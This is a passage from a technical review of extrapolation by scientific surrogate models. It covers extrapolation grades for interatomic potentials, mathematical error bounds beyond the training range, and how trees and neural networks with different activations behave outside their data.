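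Another definition counted a prediction as inside the domain if its error was smaller than the average error of always predicting the mean. Schultz and colleagues tried four types of model on five datasets, one of them synthetic, and chose the threshold on d that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score exceeded 0.7 in 18 of the 20 cases, but this overstates how well the test worked. In seven of the 20, the best threshold accepted practically every prediction. In the other 13 it was 0.99 or 1.00, so the test was in effect only checking whether any training data was nearby.

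The results were much better when Schultz and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by d and used the average error of each bin. The separation was perfect in 16 of the 20 cases, though they warn that choosing the threshold on the same bins may have inflated this result. Density seems better at identifying unreliable regions than individual wrong predictions. Schultz and colleagues also expect it to work poorly with a very large number of inputs.

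### The extrapolation grade

Interatomic potentials have such inputs, and developers of these models often use a test that takes the form of the model into account. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, introduced it for potentials that write the energy of an arrangement of atoms x as

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θ_m b_m(x),

where the functions b_j are fixed and fitting determines the coefficients θ_j. Each arrangement becomes a row of m numbers, b₁(x) to b_m(x). From the training set, an algorithm called MaxVol looks for the m rows that span the largest volume, which means that the matrix **A** they form has the largest determinant in absolute value. Statisticians call this criterion D-optimality, and the chosen arrangements are the active set. For a new arrangement, the test computes

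(c₁ … c_m) = (b₁(x) … b_m(x)) **A**⁻¹

and takes the largest |c_j| as the extrapolation grade γ. No quantum-mechanical calculation is necessary.

Replacing the j-th member of the active set with the new arrangement would multiply the volume by |c_j|, so a grade above 1 means that such a replacement would enlarge the volume. If the potential has been fitted to the active set alone, the c_j are also the weights in its prediction, c₁E(x₁) + … + c_mE(x_m), where the energies E(x_j) are known.

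For example, a straight line fitted on the interval from −1 to 1 has two basis functions, 1 and x, and its active set is the two ends of the interval. The weights at a point x are (1 − x)/2 and (1 + x)/2, so the grade is (1 + |x|)/2. It is 1 at the ends, 1.5 at x = 2 and 2 at x = 3.

Unlike the weights in the hull test, these may be negative and need not add up to 1. The region with a grade of 1 or less is a slanted box in the space of the functions b_j. The box contains the hull of the training points and is usually much larger, so the grade does not reject every new input in high dimensions. Like the hull, the box can contain large regions without training points.

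*Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) generalises the grade to potentials that are not linear in their parameters. The usual method replaces each b_j with the derivative of the energy with respect to the j-th parameter. One can also grade each atom's neighbourhood separately, which *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes as more sensitive than grading the whole arrangement.

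In practice, the limits are higher than 1. In *The MLIP package*, Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020) typically save an arrangement for a new quantum-mechanical calculation when its grade exceeds about 2 and stop the simulation when it exceeds about 10. In one of their examples, a potential for aluminium was first trained on ten arrangements. The second attempt at a simulation lasted four time steps before the grade passed 10. After 58 rounds of adding data and refitting, the simulation ran for all 10,000 steps. Over the same rounds, the force error on a separate validation set fell only from 13.5% to 12%, so it gave little indication of which version could complete the simulation.

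Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, compared the grade with actual errors for copper. They trained a potential on structures close in energy to the normal crystal and tested it on a set ten times larger that extended to atoms pulled completely apart. No structure had a large error and a small grade, but some had a large grade and a small error, and errors stayed fairly small up to grades of about 10. The grade was thus useful as a warning but did not estimate the size of the error. For this potential, it did about as well as the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained models, with less computation.

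### A grade for foundation potentials

Recent foundation potentials cover most of the periodic table, so a single active set can enclose large empty regions between different kinds of material. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, return to the Mahalanobis distance, with many centres instead of one. Their grade, CALM, uses features that the potential already computes to predict the energy. For each chemical element, they group the training atoms by these features into up to 16 clusters. The grade of a new atom is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster, divided by a threshold near the upper end of the training distances in that cluster. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms have a grade above 1.

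They compared versions of the grade on atoms held out from the training dataset, OMat24, and on SMAX, a dataset with many arrangements unlike those in OMat24. The scores below are rank correlations between the grade, averaged over each atom's neighbourhood, and the force error. A score of 1 would mean that the grade and the error ranked the atoms identically. The last column shows whether the test flagged crystals whose atoms had been pulled apart.

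| Test | OMat24 | SMAX | Flags stretched crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, normalised features | 0.50 | 0.62 | yes |
| CALM, features without normalisation | 0.51 | 0.65 | no |
| CALM, last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 | yes |
| D-optimality, one active set per cluster | 0.43 | 0.61 | yes |
| D-optimality, one active set per element | 0.30 | 0.54 | yes |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.69 | 0.80 | yes |

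The version without normalisation has the best scores of the single-model tests but misses an obvious extrapolation. As an atom's neighbours move out of range, all its features shrink towards zero, which lies well inside the broad distribution of training features. Lysogorskiy and colleagues therefore chose the normalised version, with a few extra features to record the features' overall size. It adds from under 1% to about 6% to the compute a simulation needs, whereas the ensemble requires three models.

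When a foundation potential trained only on OMat24 was tested on SMAX, 28.9% of atoms had a grade above 1. Its mean force error was 0.123 eV/Å for atoms below that limit and 8.4 eV/Å for atoms above it, though a few extreme arrangements inflate the latter figure. When the training data included SMAX, 3.0% of atoms were above the limit.

The grade helped less when the new materials resembled the training data. On a benchmark of predicted crystals, discarding the 20% of structures with a grade above 1 lowered the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. In a test on thermal conductivity, the same limit removed two materials, both of which the potential had predicted accurately. Lysogorskiy and colleagues say that estimating the probability of a large error from a grade requires independent reference data from the intended application.

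### Variables missing from the inputs

The last hidden layer scores poorly because, in this potential, it depends on at most 17 numbers, while describing the positions of seven neighbours around an atom takes 18, even after ignoring rotations. Different arrangements can therefore produce identical features, and no test that uses those features can tell the arrangements apart.

The same is true of any variable that is not an input. If the real system depends on some z that x leaves out, a test T(x) gives the same result for every value of z. Podryabinkin and Shapeev's grade uses only the positions of atoms within a fixed distance of each other, so a crystal gets the same grade whatever its magnetic state. In the softball example, none of these tests would depend on how smooth the ball is.

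Variables that stayed constant in all the experiments are the easiest to overlook, because the data don't show whether they matter. For example, a surrogate model may predict a wing's lift from air speed and angle of attack, with validation data from clean wings in a wind tunnel. If a wing has ice on its leading edge but is at a tested speed and angle, its distance from the data is zero, because the model has no input for ice.

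## Mathematical limits on error beyond the data

The tests for extrapolation can show that an input is far from the data, but they give no figure for the error there. Any such figure rests on an assumption about the system, because data from one range are compatible with any value at all outside it. For example, let

h(x) = exp(−1/(x − 1)) for x > 1, and h(x) = 0 for x ≤ 1.

The function h is smooth everywhere, including at x = 1, where its derivatives of every order exist and equal zero. If f fits a set of data taken up to x = 1, then f + Ch fits them equally well for any number C, but the two functions differ by 0.37C at x = 2. Perfect measurements at every point up to 1, and knowing that the function is smooth, therefore put no limit on its value at 2.

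Mathematics can give the largest error that a stated assumption allows. In the bounds below, f can be the reference model, with simulation runs as the data, or the real system, with measurements as the data.

### Bounds from the derivatives inside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the derivatives of f are no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it. Taylor's theorem turns this into numbers. For a point x₀ in the observed range and a point x beyond it,

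f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(ξ)(x − x₀)

for some ξ between x₀ and x. The only unknown on the right is the slope f′(ξ), because ξ may lie outside the data. If the slope never leaves the range of values it takes inside the data, then for x > x₀

f(x₀) + (x − x₀) min f′ ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + (x − x₀) max f′,

where the minimum and maximum are over the observed range. This holds for every x₀ in that range, so one can keep the largest of the lower bounds and the smallest of the upper ones. A second-order version keeps the slope at x₀ and makes the same assumption about the second derivative. With several inputs, the assumption applies to the derivative in every direction.

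Suppose the data cover sin x from x = 0 to π/2, where its slope, cos x, falls from 1 to 0. At x = π/2 + 1, the lower and upper bounds are both tightest for x₀ = π/2, which gives 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. The true value is about 0.54, which is below the lower bound because the sine decreases after π/2 and the data contain no negative slope.

The second-order bounds do better. The second derivative, −sin x, runs from 0 to −1 inside the data and stays in that range up to x = π. At π/2 + 1 the bounds are 0.5 and 1, which include the true value. But an engineer with data only up to π/2 cannot tell whether the first-order or second-order bounds are safe. A curve that levelled off at 1 and then rose again could satisfy the first-order bounds and break the second-order ones. The second-order interval also widens with the square of the distance, and at π/2 + 3 it runs from −3.5 to 1.

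If the assumption is true, these bounds are as narrow as they can be. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that functions satisfying it come arbitrarily close to each bound. They also prove that predicting the midpoint between the bounds minimizes the worst-case mean squared error.

The width of the interval does not indicate whether the assumption is false. If engineers load a steel beam only lightly, its deflection is proportional to the load. The slope is then the same throughout the data, so its minimum and maximum are equal, and the upper and lower bounds coincide at every load. Above a certain load, however, steel yields and the beam bends much further for each added newton, so the true deflection lies outside the zero-width interval.

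Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width of their bounds on f by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score. Unlike the distance to the nearest data point, this score depends on the output. If only one of eight inputs affects f, changing the other seven does not change the score, however far the point moves. The score can also be zero within a gap in the data. For example, if f has to rise across the gap at the steepest slope seen in the data, it can only be a straight line there, so the bounds have no width.

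The score was tested on simulated functions, with half of the test points in regions without data. The error rose sharply after the first 50% of points when they were accepted in order of distance from the data, but stayed low up to about 75% when they were accepted in order of score. However, the test functions were built to satisfy the assumption.

Real data can violate the assumption, so Pfister and Bühlmann also tested two biological datasets. One relates the mass of a tree's leaves to the area of its crown, and the other an abalone's age to measurements of its shell. They sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight parts and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard 80% prediction intervals covered too few of the true values in some parts. Intervals widened with the extrapolation bounds kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann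 take this as evidence that the assumption holds for both datasets. However, only the two end parts tested prediction beyond the range of the sorted variable, because the other six had data on both sides.

The method also requires estimating derivatives from noisy data, which is difficult. With several inputs, their algorithm handles only first-order bounds. They acknowledge that a mathematical guarantee for extrapolation must rely on conditions that nobody can check.

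### Analytic functions and noisy data

The stronger assumption that a function is analytic rules out functions like h. A function is analytic if, near each point, it equals the sum of its Taylor series there. The Taylor series of h at x = 1 is zero, but h is positive just to the right, so h is not analytic. An analytic function known exactly on an interval, however short, has only one analytic continuation.

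Real data always contain errors, and extrapolation amplifies them. Demanet and Townsend worked out by how much when the samples are at equally spaced points from −1 to 1 and each has an error of at most ε.

How far f can be extrapolated from data on [−1, 1] depends on where f stops being analytic in the complex plane. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is finite for every real x but becomes infinite at x = ±i. The Bernstein ellipse with parameter ρ has foci at −1 and 1 and semi-axes that add up to ρ, and it crosses the real line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. The largest such ellipse inside which f is analytic sets the limit of extrapolation. For 1/(1 + x²), this ellipse passes through ±i and has semi-axes of 1 and √2, so ρ is 2.414 and the limit is x = 1.414, although the function is smooth there. Runge's function, 1/(1 + 25x²), is infinite at ±0.2i, much closer to the interval, so its limit is 1.02.

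A vibrating structure shows the same effect. Suppose engineers shake it at frequencies up to 1, in scaled units, and it has a lightly damped resonance at 1.2. The formula for its response becomes infinite at a complex frequency close to 1.2, so the limit on extrapolation is near the resonance.

To find the error short of the limit, Demanet and Townsend write f as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials,

f(x) = c₀T₀(x) + c₁T₁(x) + c₂T₂(x) + …

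Each T_n stays between −1 and 1 inside the interval. Beyond it, T_n is at most zⁿ, where z = x + √(x² − 1). If |f| is at most Q inside the ellipse, then |c_n| is at most 2Q/ρⁿ.

Fitting a polynomial of degree M by least squares produces an error of two kinds at a point x > 1. The fit leaves out the terms above degree M, which together come to about Q(z/ρ)^M. This falls as M grows, because z is smaller than ρ up to the limit. The noise also puts errors of about ε into the fitted coefficients, and the polynomials amplify these to about εz^M, which rises as M grows. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, so the best degree is

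M = log(Q/ε) / log ρ,

and the error is then about

Q(ε/Q)^α, with α = 1 − log z / log ρ.

The exponent α falls from 1 at the edge of the data, where the error is about as large as the noise, to 0 at the limit. Where α is one half, half of the correct digits are lost.

The table shows the result for 1/(1 + x²) at three noise levels, with Q set to 1 and the constant factors omitted.

| x | True value | α | Error, noise 10⁻³ | Error, noise 10⁻⁶ | Error, noise 10⁻¹² |
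|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1.414 | 0.33 | 0 | no control | no control | no control |

One of the omitted factors, 1/(1 − z/ρ), rises from 2.8 at x = 1.1 to 8.5 at x = 1.3, so the guaranteed errors are larger than these. Even without this factor, noise of one part in a thousand leaves an error as large as the function at x = 1.3, which lies past the edge of the data by only 15% of their width.

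With a noise of 10⁻⁶, the best polynomial degree is 15, and a stable fit of that degree takes about 1,000 samples under the ½√N rule. With only 101 samples, the error at x = 1.2 is about 0.27 instead of 0.02. Using more than about 1,000 samples does not improve the guarantee if the sample errors can be systematic, as a solver's errors can.

Independent random errors average out, but slowly. At x = 1.2, each additional degree reduces the error from missing terms by 23% but multiplies the amplified noise by 1.86, so keeping the noise term constant takes 3.5 times as many samples. Demanet and Townsend show that this exponential oversampling can make the extrapolation arbitrarily accurate, but they describe it as prohibitive.

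### Why no other method does better

It is natural to ask whether a neural network or some cleverer method could beat a polynomial here. Demanet and Townsend prove that none can, apart from constant factors. They construct a function g that is almost invisible in the data. It is a multiple of the Chebyshev terms above degree K,

g(x) = (1 − 1/ρ) [T_{K+1}(x)/ρ^{K+1} + T_{K+2}(x)/ρ^{K+2} + …],

where K is log(1/ε)/log ρ, rounded down. Inside the interval every T_n is at most 1 in size, so g is at most the sum of a geometric series, which comes to 1/ρ^{K+1} and is smaller than ε. Beyond the interval the polynomials grow, and g becomes about as large as the error in the table.

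Suppose that every sample is zero. Because each sample can be off by up to ε, the true function could be zero everywhere, or it could be g. Any method turns these samples into one prediction at x, so its prediction is off by at least half of g(x) for one of the two functions.

The proof applies to methods that assume only that f is analytic and bounded in the ellipse. Someone who knew that f had the form 1/(1 + ax²) for some unknown a could estimate a from the same samples and predict f at x = 1.3, or at x = 3, with an error not much larger than the noise.

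For a function that is analytic in the whole complex plane, such as sin τx, only noise limits extrapolation, because the function has no singularities. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, studied functions that grow no faster than exp(τ|x|) in the complex plane. From data with noise level ε, they can recover such a function up to a distance roughly proportional to (1/τ) log(1/ε), so cutting the noise from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only about doubles that distance. They prove that no method does essentially better. They also describe a result by Trefethen for functions that are analytic only in a strip around the real line, where the number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance from the data.

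### Average error under a new distribution

Machine-learning theory usually bounds the average error rather than the error at one point. Let P be the distribution of conditions in the training data and P′ the distribution in use. Suppose f and the surrogate S have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_S, meaning that their values change by at most L_f and L_S, respectively, per unit of distance between inputs. The error |f − S| then changes by at most L_f + L_S per unit of distance.

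The Wasserstein distance W(P, P′) is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the points of P to turn them into P′. Moving a point by a distance t changes the error there by at most (L_f + L_S)t. Averaging over all the points gives

average error under P′ ≤ average error under P + (L_f + L_S) W(P, P′).

The bound needs few assumptions and applies to any kind of surrogate. It is useful when the shift is small. If ten inputs vary uniformly from −1 to 1 in training and from −1.01 to 1.01 in use, W is about 0.02. Widening the range in use to −1.5 to 1.5 raises W to about 0.9. With L_f + L_S = 2, the bound adds 1.8 to the training error, which makes it uninformative for an output that varies by about 1.

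As Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) point out in *Into the Danger Zone*, more training data can bring the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second, which depends only on the shift and the Lipschitz constants. The second term remains because the assumption is weak enough to permit a function that is zero throughout the training range and starts to climb at its edge. The data also do not determine L_f, just as they did not determine the bound on the second derivative for interpolation.

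The added term can compound when a model's output affects its next input. *WaSP* (2026), a pipeline that generates training data for neural operators without running a solver, includes a worst-case bound of this kind for repeated steps. In this bound, each step multiplies the shift from earlier steps by a constant, the product of two Lipschitz constants. If the constant is 2, an error in the first of ten steps can grow about a thousandfold by the end. If the constant is below 1, early errors shrink with each step.

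### A bound that multiplies the error

Adcock and colleagues replace the added term with a factor. Consider a class of models, for instance all polynomials up to some degree. Any two members of the class differ by some amount on the training conditions and by some amount on the new ones. Define Δ as the largest possible value of

(largest difference on the new conditions) / (root-mean-square difference on the training conditions).

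For straight-line models with one input, trained on the range from −1 to 1 and used from −ω to ω, Δ = √(1 + 3ω²). This gives Δ = 2 when ω = 1 and about 2.8 when ω = 1.5. For polynomials of degree 10, Δ is about 14,000 when ω = 1.5.

Let S be the fitted model and g any other member of the class. The error of S at a new condition is at most |f − g| + |g − S|. The second part is at most Δ times the root-mean-square difference between g and S in training, and this in turn is at most the training error of g plus that of S. Therefore

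largest new error of S ≤ Δ × (training error of S) + Δ × (training error of g) + (largest new error of g).

The last two terms are small if the class contains some g that is close to f on both sets of conditions. The bound then goes to zero with the training error, even if every new condition lies outside the training range.

A class rich enough to contain a good g tends to have a huge Δ. Adcock and colleagues limit Δ by choosing which polynomial terms to keep. They give a term of degree n in a single input the weight (2n + 1)ζ^{2n}, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1) is the value of z at the edge of the new range. The weight of a term that combines several inputs is the product of the weights for each input. If the weights of the terms add up to at most k, then Δ is at most √k. With ω = 1.5, a constant has weight 1, a linear term 21 and a quadratic term 235. A limit of k = 100 therefore allows linear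 terms in at most four inputs and no quadratic terms.

### The condition on smoothness

Whether such a restricted polynomial can be close to f depends on how smooth f is in each input. Adcock and colleagues assign a number b_i to each input and a total β to the function. They require f to be analytic for every combination of Bernstein ellipses with

b₁(a₁ − 1) + b₂(a₂ − 1) + … ≤ β,

where a_i is the point at which the ellipse for input i crosses the real line. A small b_i means that f stays analytic far beyond the training range in that input. The number of inputs may be infinite, which is the natural setting for a surrogate whose input is a whole field. They cite earlier proofs that the solutions of many differential equations, including those for diffusion and heat flow, depend on their parameters in this way.

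If input i varies from −1 to 1 in training and from −ω_i to ω_i in use, the main condition for successful extrapolation is

b₁(ζ₁^s − 1) + b₂(ζ₂^s − 1) + … < β, with s = 2/p − 1.

The products b_iζ_i^s must also shrink fast enough as i grows. The largest error over the new range falls roughly as 1/m^{1/p − 1} for m training samples, where p is between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the error falls as 1/m and s is 3. A smaller p makes the error fall faster but raises s, which requires a smoother function or a smaller step beyond the data.

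The guarantee weakens quickly with distance from the data. One of their test functions has 32 inputs and is a product of factors proportional to 1/(x_i + 1 + 2i²), so it becomes infinite at x₁ = −3, at x₂ = −9 and further out for the other inputs. When every input ranges up to 1.1, the guaranteed error falls as m^(−0.41), where m is the amount of data, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 280 times as much data. At 1.2 the exponent is −0.15 and the same reduction takes about six million times as much data, and from 1.343 onwards there is no guarantee.

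In the experiment, the error still fell steadily when the inputs ranged up to 1.6 and 1.8. Adcock and colleagues ran it with a different polynomial method, which adds terms step by step and has no guarantee of its own. They conclude that their condition may be stricter than necessary.

### The "blessing of high dimensionality"

When one fits a polynomial to an analytic function of one input, the error inside the data range falls exponentially as one adds terms, but the error of a stable extrapolation falls only as a power of the amount of data. With very many inputs, the error inside the range already falls only as a power, so a stable extrapolation to a somewhat larger range can keep the same power, with only a worse constant in front. Adcock and colleagues call these matching rates a "blessing of high dimensionality", though a function with many inputs is still harder to learn than one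 with few.

The effect depends on f varying less and less, and more and more smoothly, with the later inputs. If f is smooth enough, the new range can widen without limit from one input to the next.

When a surrogate takes a field as input, the field can be written as a sum of patterns, from broad to fine, each with its own coefficient. A field rougher than any in the training data has larger coefficients on the fine patterns, so the surrogate must extrapolate in those coefficients. The Humboldt Glacier surrogate would have to do this if the real bed friction varied over shorter distances than the training fields. According to the theory, a surrogate can handle rougher fields if the fine patterns affect the output smoothly enough.

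### Experiments with neural networks

Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks, in one test on a standard ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. They scaled each input to run from −1 to 1 in training, then widened the ranges by a fraction θ of the distance to the nearest singularity, which varied by input. For θ = 0.1, the widened region has 28 times the volume of the training region, so 96% of it lies outside the training region. The Wasserstein distance for this test is about 9.1θ.

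The network had 15 layers of 150 units and was trained on 10 to 1,280 samples. At every θ tested, its error fell as a power of the number of samples, more slowly for larger θ, and the squared error was far below the Wasserstein distance. That comparison is rough because it leaves out constants in the additive bound. The steady fall in error is the stronger evidence, since an added term that does not depend on the data cannot explain it.

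In tests on formulas for an electrical circuit and a piston, error fell more slowly with added data outside the training range. For the circuit, which has six inputs, the error scaled with the amount of data m as m^−0.4 inside the training range and m^−0.19 when the input ranges were 1.3 times as wide. Halving the error therefore took about 6 times as much data inside the training range and about 38 times as much over the wider ranges. For the piston, which has seven inputs, the exponents were −0.44 inside and −0.21 at 1.4 times the width.

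In the Navier–Stokes test, Adcock and colleagues trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that works partly on the frequency components of a field, to predict a two-dimensional flow from its initial swirl. The Reynolds number was 1,000, the grid had 64 × 64 points, and the training sets ranged from 150 to 4,800 flows. They then tested the network on 200 flows with rougher starting fields than those in training. The error fell with more training data at every level of roughness, though more slowly for the rougher fields, and was again much smaller than the Wasserstein distance. Training and testing used the same equations, viscosity and forcing, so the test covers only new starting fields.

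A test on flow through porous material changed the inputs more. The network learned from smoothly varying permeability fields and then predicted the pressure in materials with abrupt boundaries, such as one with round inclusions. Its error still fell with more training data, though slowly.

### What the theory leaves open

Adcock and colleagues describe analyticity as a strong assumption that some problems do not meet. Melting and buckling are examples, so the theorems do not guarantee the accuracy of a surrogate that has to predict across a melting point or buckling load.

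The models in the theorems also differ from those in the experiments. The polynomial method in the main theorem is generally impractical because it requires solving a separate least-squares problem for every admissible set of terms. The networks in the theorems are specially constructed to imitate polynomials and do no better than them. Both methods require knowing in advance how far the new range extends. The networks in the experiments extrapolated successfully without this information, which the theory does not explain. The theorems also assume that training inputs have a bounded range, whereas the operator experiments drew their fields from Gaussian or related distributions, which are unbounded.

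Noise limits the accuracy here, as it does with one input. With p = ½, if every sample may be wrong by up to 10⁻⁶, the main theorem guarantees an accuracy of about 10⁻⁴ at best, ignoring constants. Adcock and colleagues suspect that a better method or analysis would improve on this.

An engineer also cannot turn the result into an error bar, because the constant in front of the rate depends on b₁, b₂, … and β, which are usually unknown for a simulation code and cannot be determined from the training data. Adcock and colleagues could measure the error in their experiments only because they could compute the true function outside the training range.

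Finally, the theory covers only new inputs to one fixed function or operator. Adcock and colleagues exclude predictions for equations absent from the training data, predictions on finer grids, and extrapolation in time. These guarantees therefore do not cover running the Humboldt surrogate past the end of its training data.

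## How learned models behave outside their training data

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst function that an assumption allows. A trained model makes one prediction at each condition outside its data, and the form of the model largely determines that prediction. Two models that agree everywhere inside the range of the data can therefore differ widely outside it. A simple example is learning the function y = x² from data between x = −1 and 1, then predicting its value at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

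### Tree ensembles predict a constant

A decision tree divides the inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether x is below 0.4, and predicts the average of the training outputs in each resulting cell. The thresholds all lie within the range of the data, so any x above 1, the top of that range, falls into the same cell as the last data points and gets the same prediction, slightly under 1. Random forests average many trees and gradient boosting adds many together, so their predictions are also constant beyond the data. With several inputs, if only some are out of range, the prediction still varies with the others.

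Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, trained a random forest of ten trees on the relationship y = x, with data from 400 to 1000. The forest could only produce values between 417 and 980, so its error at x = 1400 is about 420. Tuning the settings of this and similar methods did not help. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which uses no trees, behaved the same way. It averages the outputs of the closest training points, and beyond the edge of the data these are always the same few points.

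A random forest cannot predict a property value above the highest in its training data, so it is a poor tool for finding a record-breaking alloy.

A Gaussian process returns to its mean function within a few length scales of the data. Yu and colleagues' Gaussian process followed the line y = x closely up to 1400, which can happen when the length scale is long compared with the range of the data. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, has no fixed behaviour outside the data. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (Ramlan and Kronberger, 2025) describes it as prone to unreliable extrapolation. A term such as 1/(x − 2) may cause no problems between −1 and 1 but ruin predictions near x = 2, where it diverges.

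### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, wx + b). Each unit is zero on one side of a breakpoint and a straight line on the other. The network is therefore piecewise linear with finitely many breakpoints, and it is a straight line beyond the last one.

This argument puts no limit on how far beyond the data the last breakpoint lies. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that when a very wide two-layer network is trained by gradient descent, its slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. They also trained networks with various depths, widths and training settings, and found that just outside the training data, a straight line already explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along a ray.

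For x², the slope at the edge of the data is 2, so a network that continues at that slope predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3. In general its error is

x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)²,

which grows with the square of the distance past the edge. It is 1 at x = 2, 4 at x = 3 and 81 at x = 10. A real network may do slightly worse, because its last segment fits a stretch of the curve and not the tangent at the edge. If the last breakpoint is at 0.8 and the network is exact there and at 1, the slope is 1.8 and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.6.

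More data between −1 and 1 would bring that prediction closer to 5 but not to 9. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with a network of twelve ReLU units and raised the number of data points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.40 to 0.05, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data improved the placement of the breakpoints. A larger network would have more breakpoints, but its prediction would still follow a straight line beyond the last one.

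The straight line can be correct if the true function is also linear along every ray. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network trained on a linear function learns it everywhere, given enough data in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or kept some inputs to one sign, the extrapolation error was much larger. Engineering inputs such as pressure and speed are usually all positive, but the common practice of subtracting each input's mean puts the origin among the data. Subtracting the mean does not help with an input that never varied, such as the ice on a wing in the earlier example.

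A ReLU network can also extrapolate a function with a kink. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network trained on |x| recovers it and extrapolates with almost no error, provided that the training range includes the kink at zero. For the lightly loaded steel beam of the previous section, the kink at the yield load lies outside the data, so a network trained on those data would miss it.

### Other activation functions

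Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² from −3 to 3 with three networks of 64 units each, using ReLU, sigmoid and GELU units respectively. All three were accurate inside the range and wrong just outside it. If the ReLU network continues past x = 3 with the slope of 6 that x² has there, it predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

A sigmoid unit levels off on both sides, so a network of sigmoid units does too. In this example, the network's output approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These plateaus depend on which units are still active far from the origin and how much each contributes, not on the value at the edge of the data, which is 9.

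GELU is the smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. A unit computes xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it grows like x on one side and approaches zero on the other. One might therefore expect a GELU network to diverge on one side and flatten on the other. But a network normally contains units with input weights of both signs. Adding two mirror-image units gives

xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x erf(x/√2),

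which grows like |x| in both directions. In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the slopes far from the data were +5.5 on the right and −5.9 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network's output was about 1,100 and 1,180, and the true value is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues repeated the fit for several widths, and 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The exception, in which every input weight was positive, flattened on the left. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the true curve more closely than the other two, so an activation that fails badly far away can still be the best choice for a short step.

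Xu and colleagues tested tanh, cosine and x² activations and found that a network extrapolates well when its activation resembles the true function. However, a similar activation is not always enough. A two-layer network with x² activations extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the layers produces polynomials of higher degree.

Large networks with high-dimensional inputs can drift towards a constant output as the inputs become less familiar. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues that showed this on eight datasets, where the constant was close to the best single prediction for the training data as a whole. Rocha and colleagues attribute this behaviour to normalisation layers, which keep the internal values bounded, and to outputs that cannot grow without limit. They restrict their own claim that predictions diverge to regression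 networks without such limits. They also consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion than a runaway one.

Rocha and colleagues conclude from this that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. That is reasonable if predictions must be exact however far they are from the data. But engineers often need only a small error at a modest distance, and the networks that Adcock and colleagues trained on the wing-weight formula achieved this without reproducing the formula.

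### Models that use their own output as input

Many surrogates for systems that change over time predict one step ahead, and the user applies them repeatedly:

u₁ = S(u₀), u₂ = S(u₁), u₃ = S(u₂), …

The training data are usually pairs of successive states from a solver. From the second step onwards, the surrogate's input is its own output, which contains small errors that no solver state has, such as a slight ripple or a little missing mass. Let ε be the error a single step adds, and let L be the factor by which a step multiplies an error already present. After n steps the error is at most

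ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.01 for L = 0.9, 0.05 for L = 1 and 1.2 for L = 1.1. When L is 1, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, much like the difference in ice thickness between the Humboldt surrogate and its reference model after year 100.

The formula is optimistic because it keeps ε fixed. Developers measure ε on solver states, which belong to the training domain. As errors accumulate, the inputs move away from those states, and the error per step may grow, which moves the next input further away. Single-step tests cannot detect this growth.

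Even a surrogate that accumulates no error can leave its training domain, because the real system may evolve into states that the training runs never reached. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (Bonneville, Bieberdorf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which molten copper penetrates a tantalum-titanium alloy and dissolves the titanium. A phase-field simulation represents the boundary between two materials by a variable that changes smoothly from 0 to 1. The solver needs about an hour on 64 processor cores to simulate 50,000 time steps, and the surrogate covers the same interval in 0.15 seconds.

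The surrogate is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every location, so it can run on a larger piece of metal than it was trained on. Bonneville and colleagues doubled the height of the domain and ran the surrogate for more than two and a half times the training period. They compared the results with ten solver runs for each alloy.

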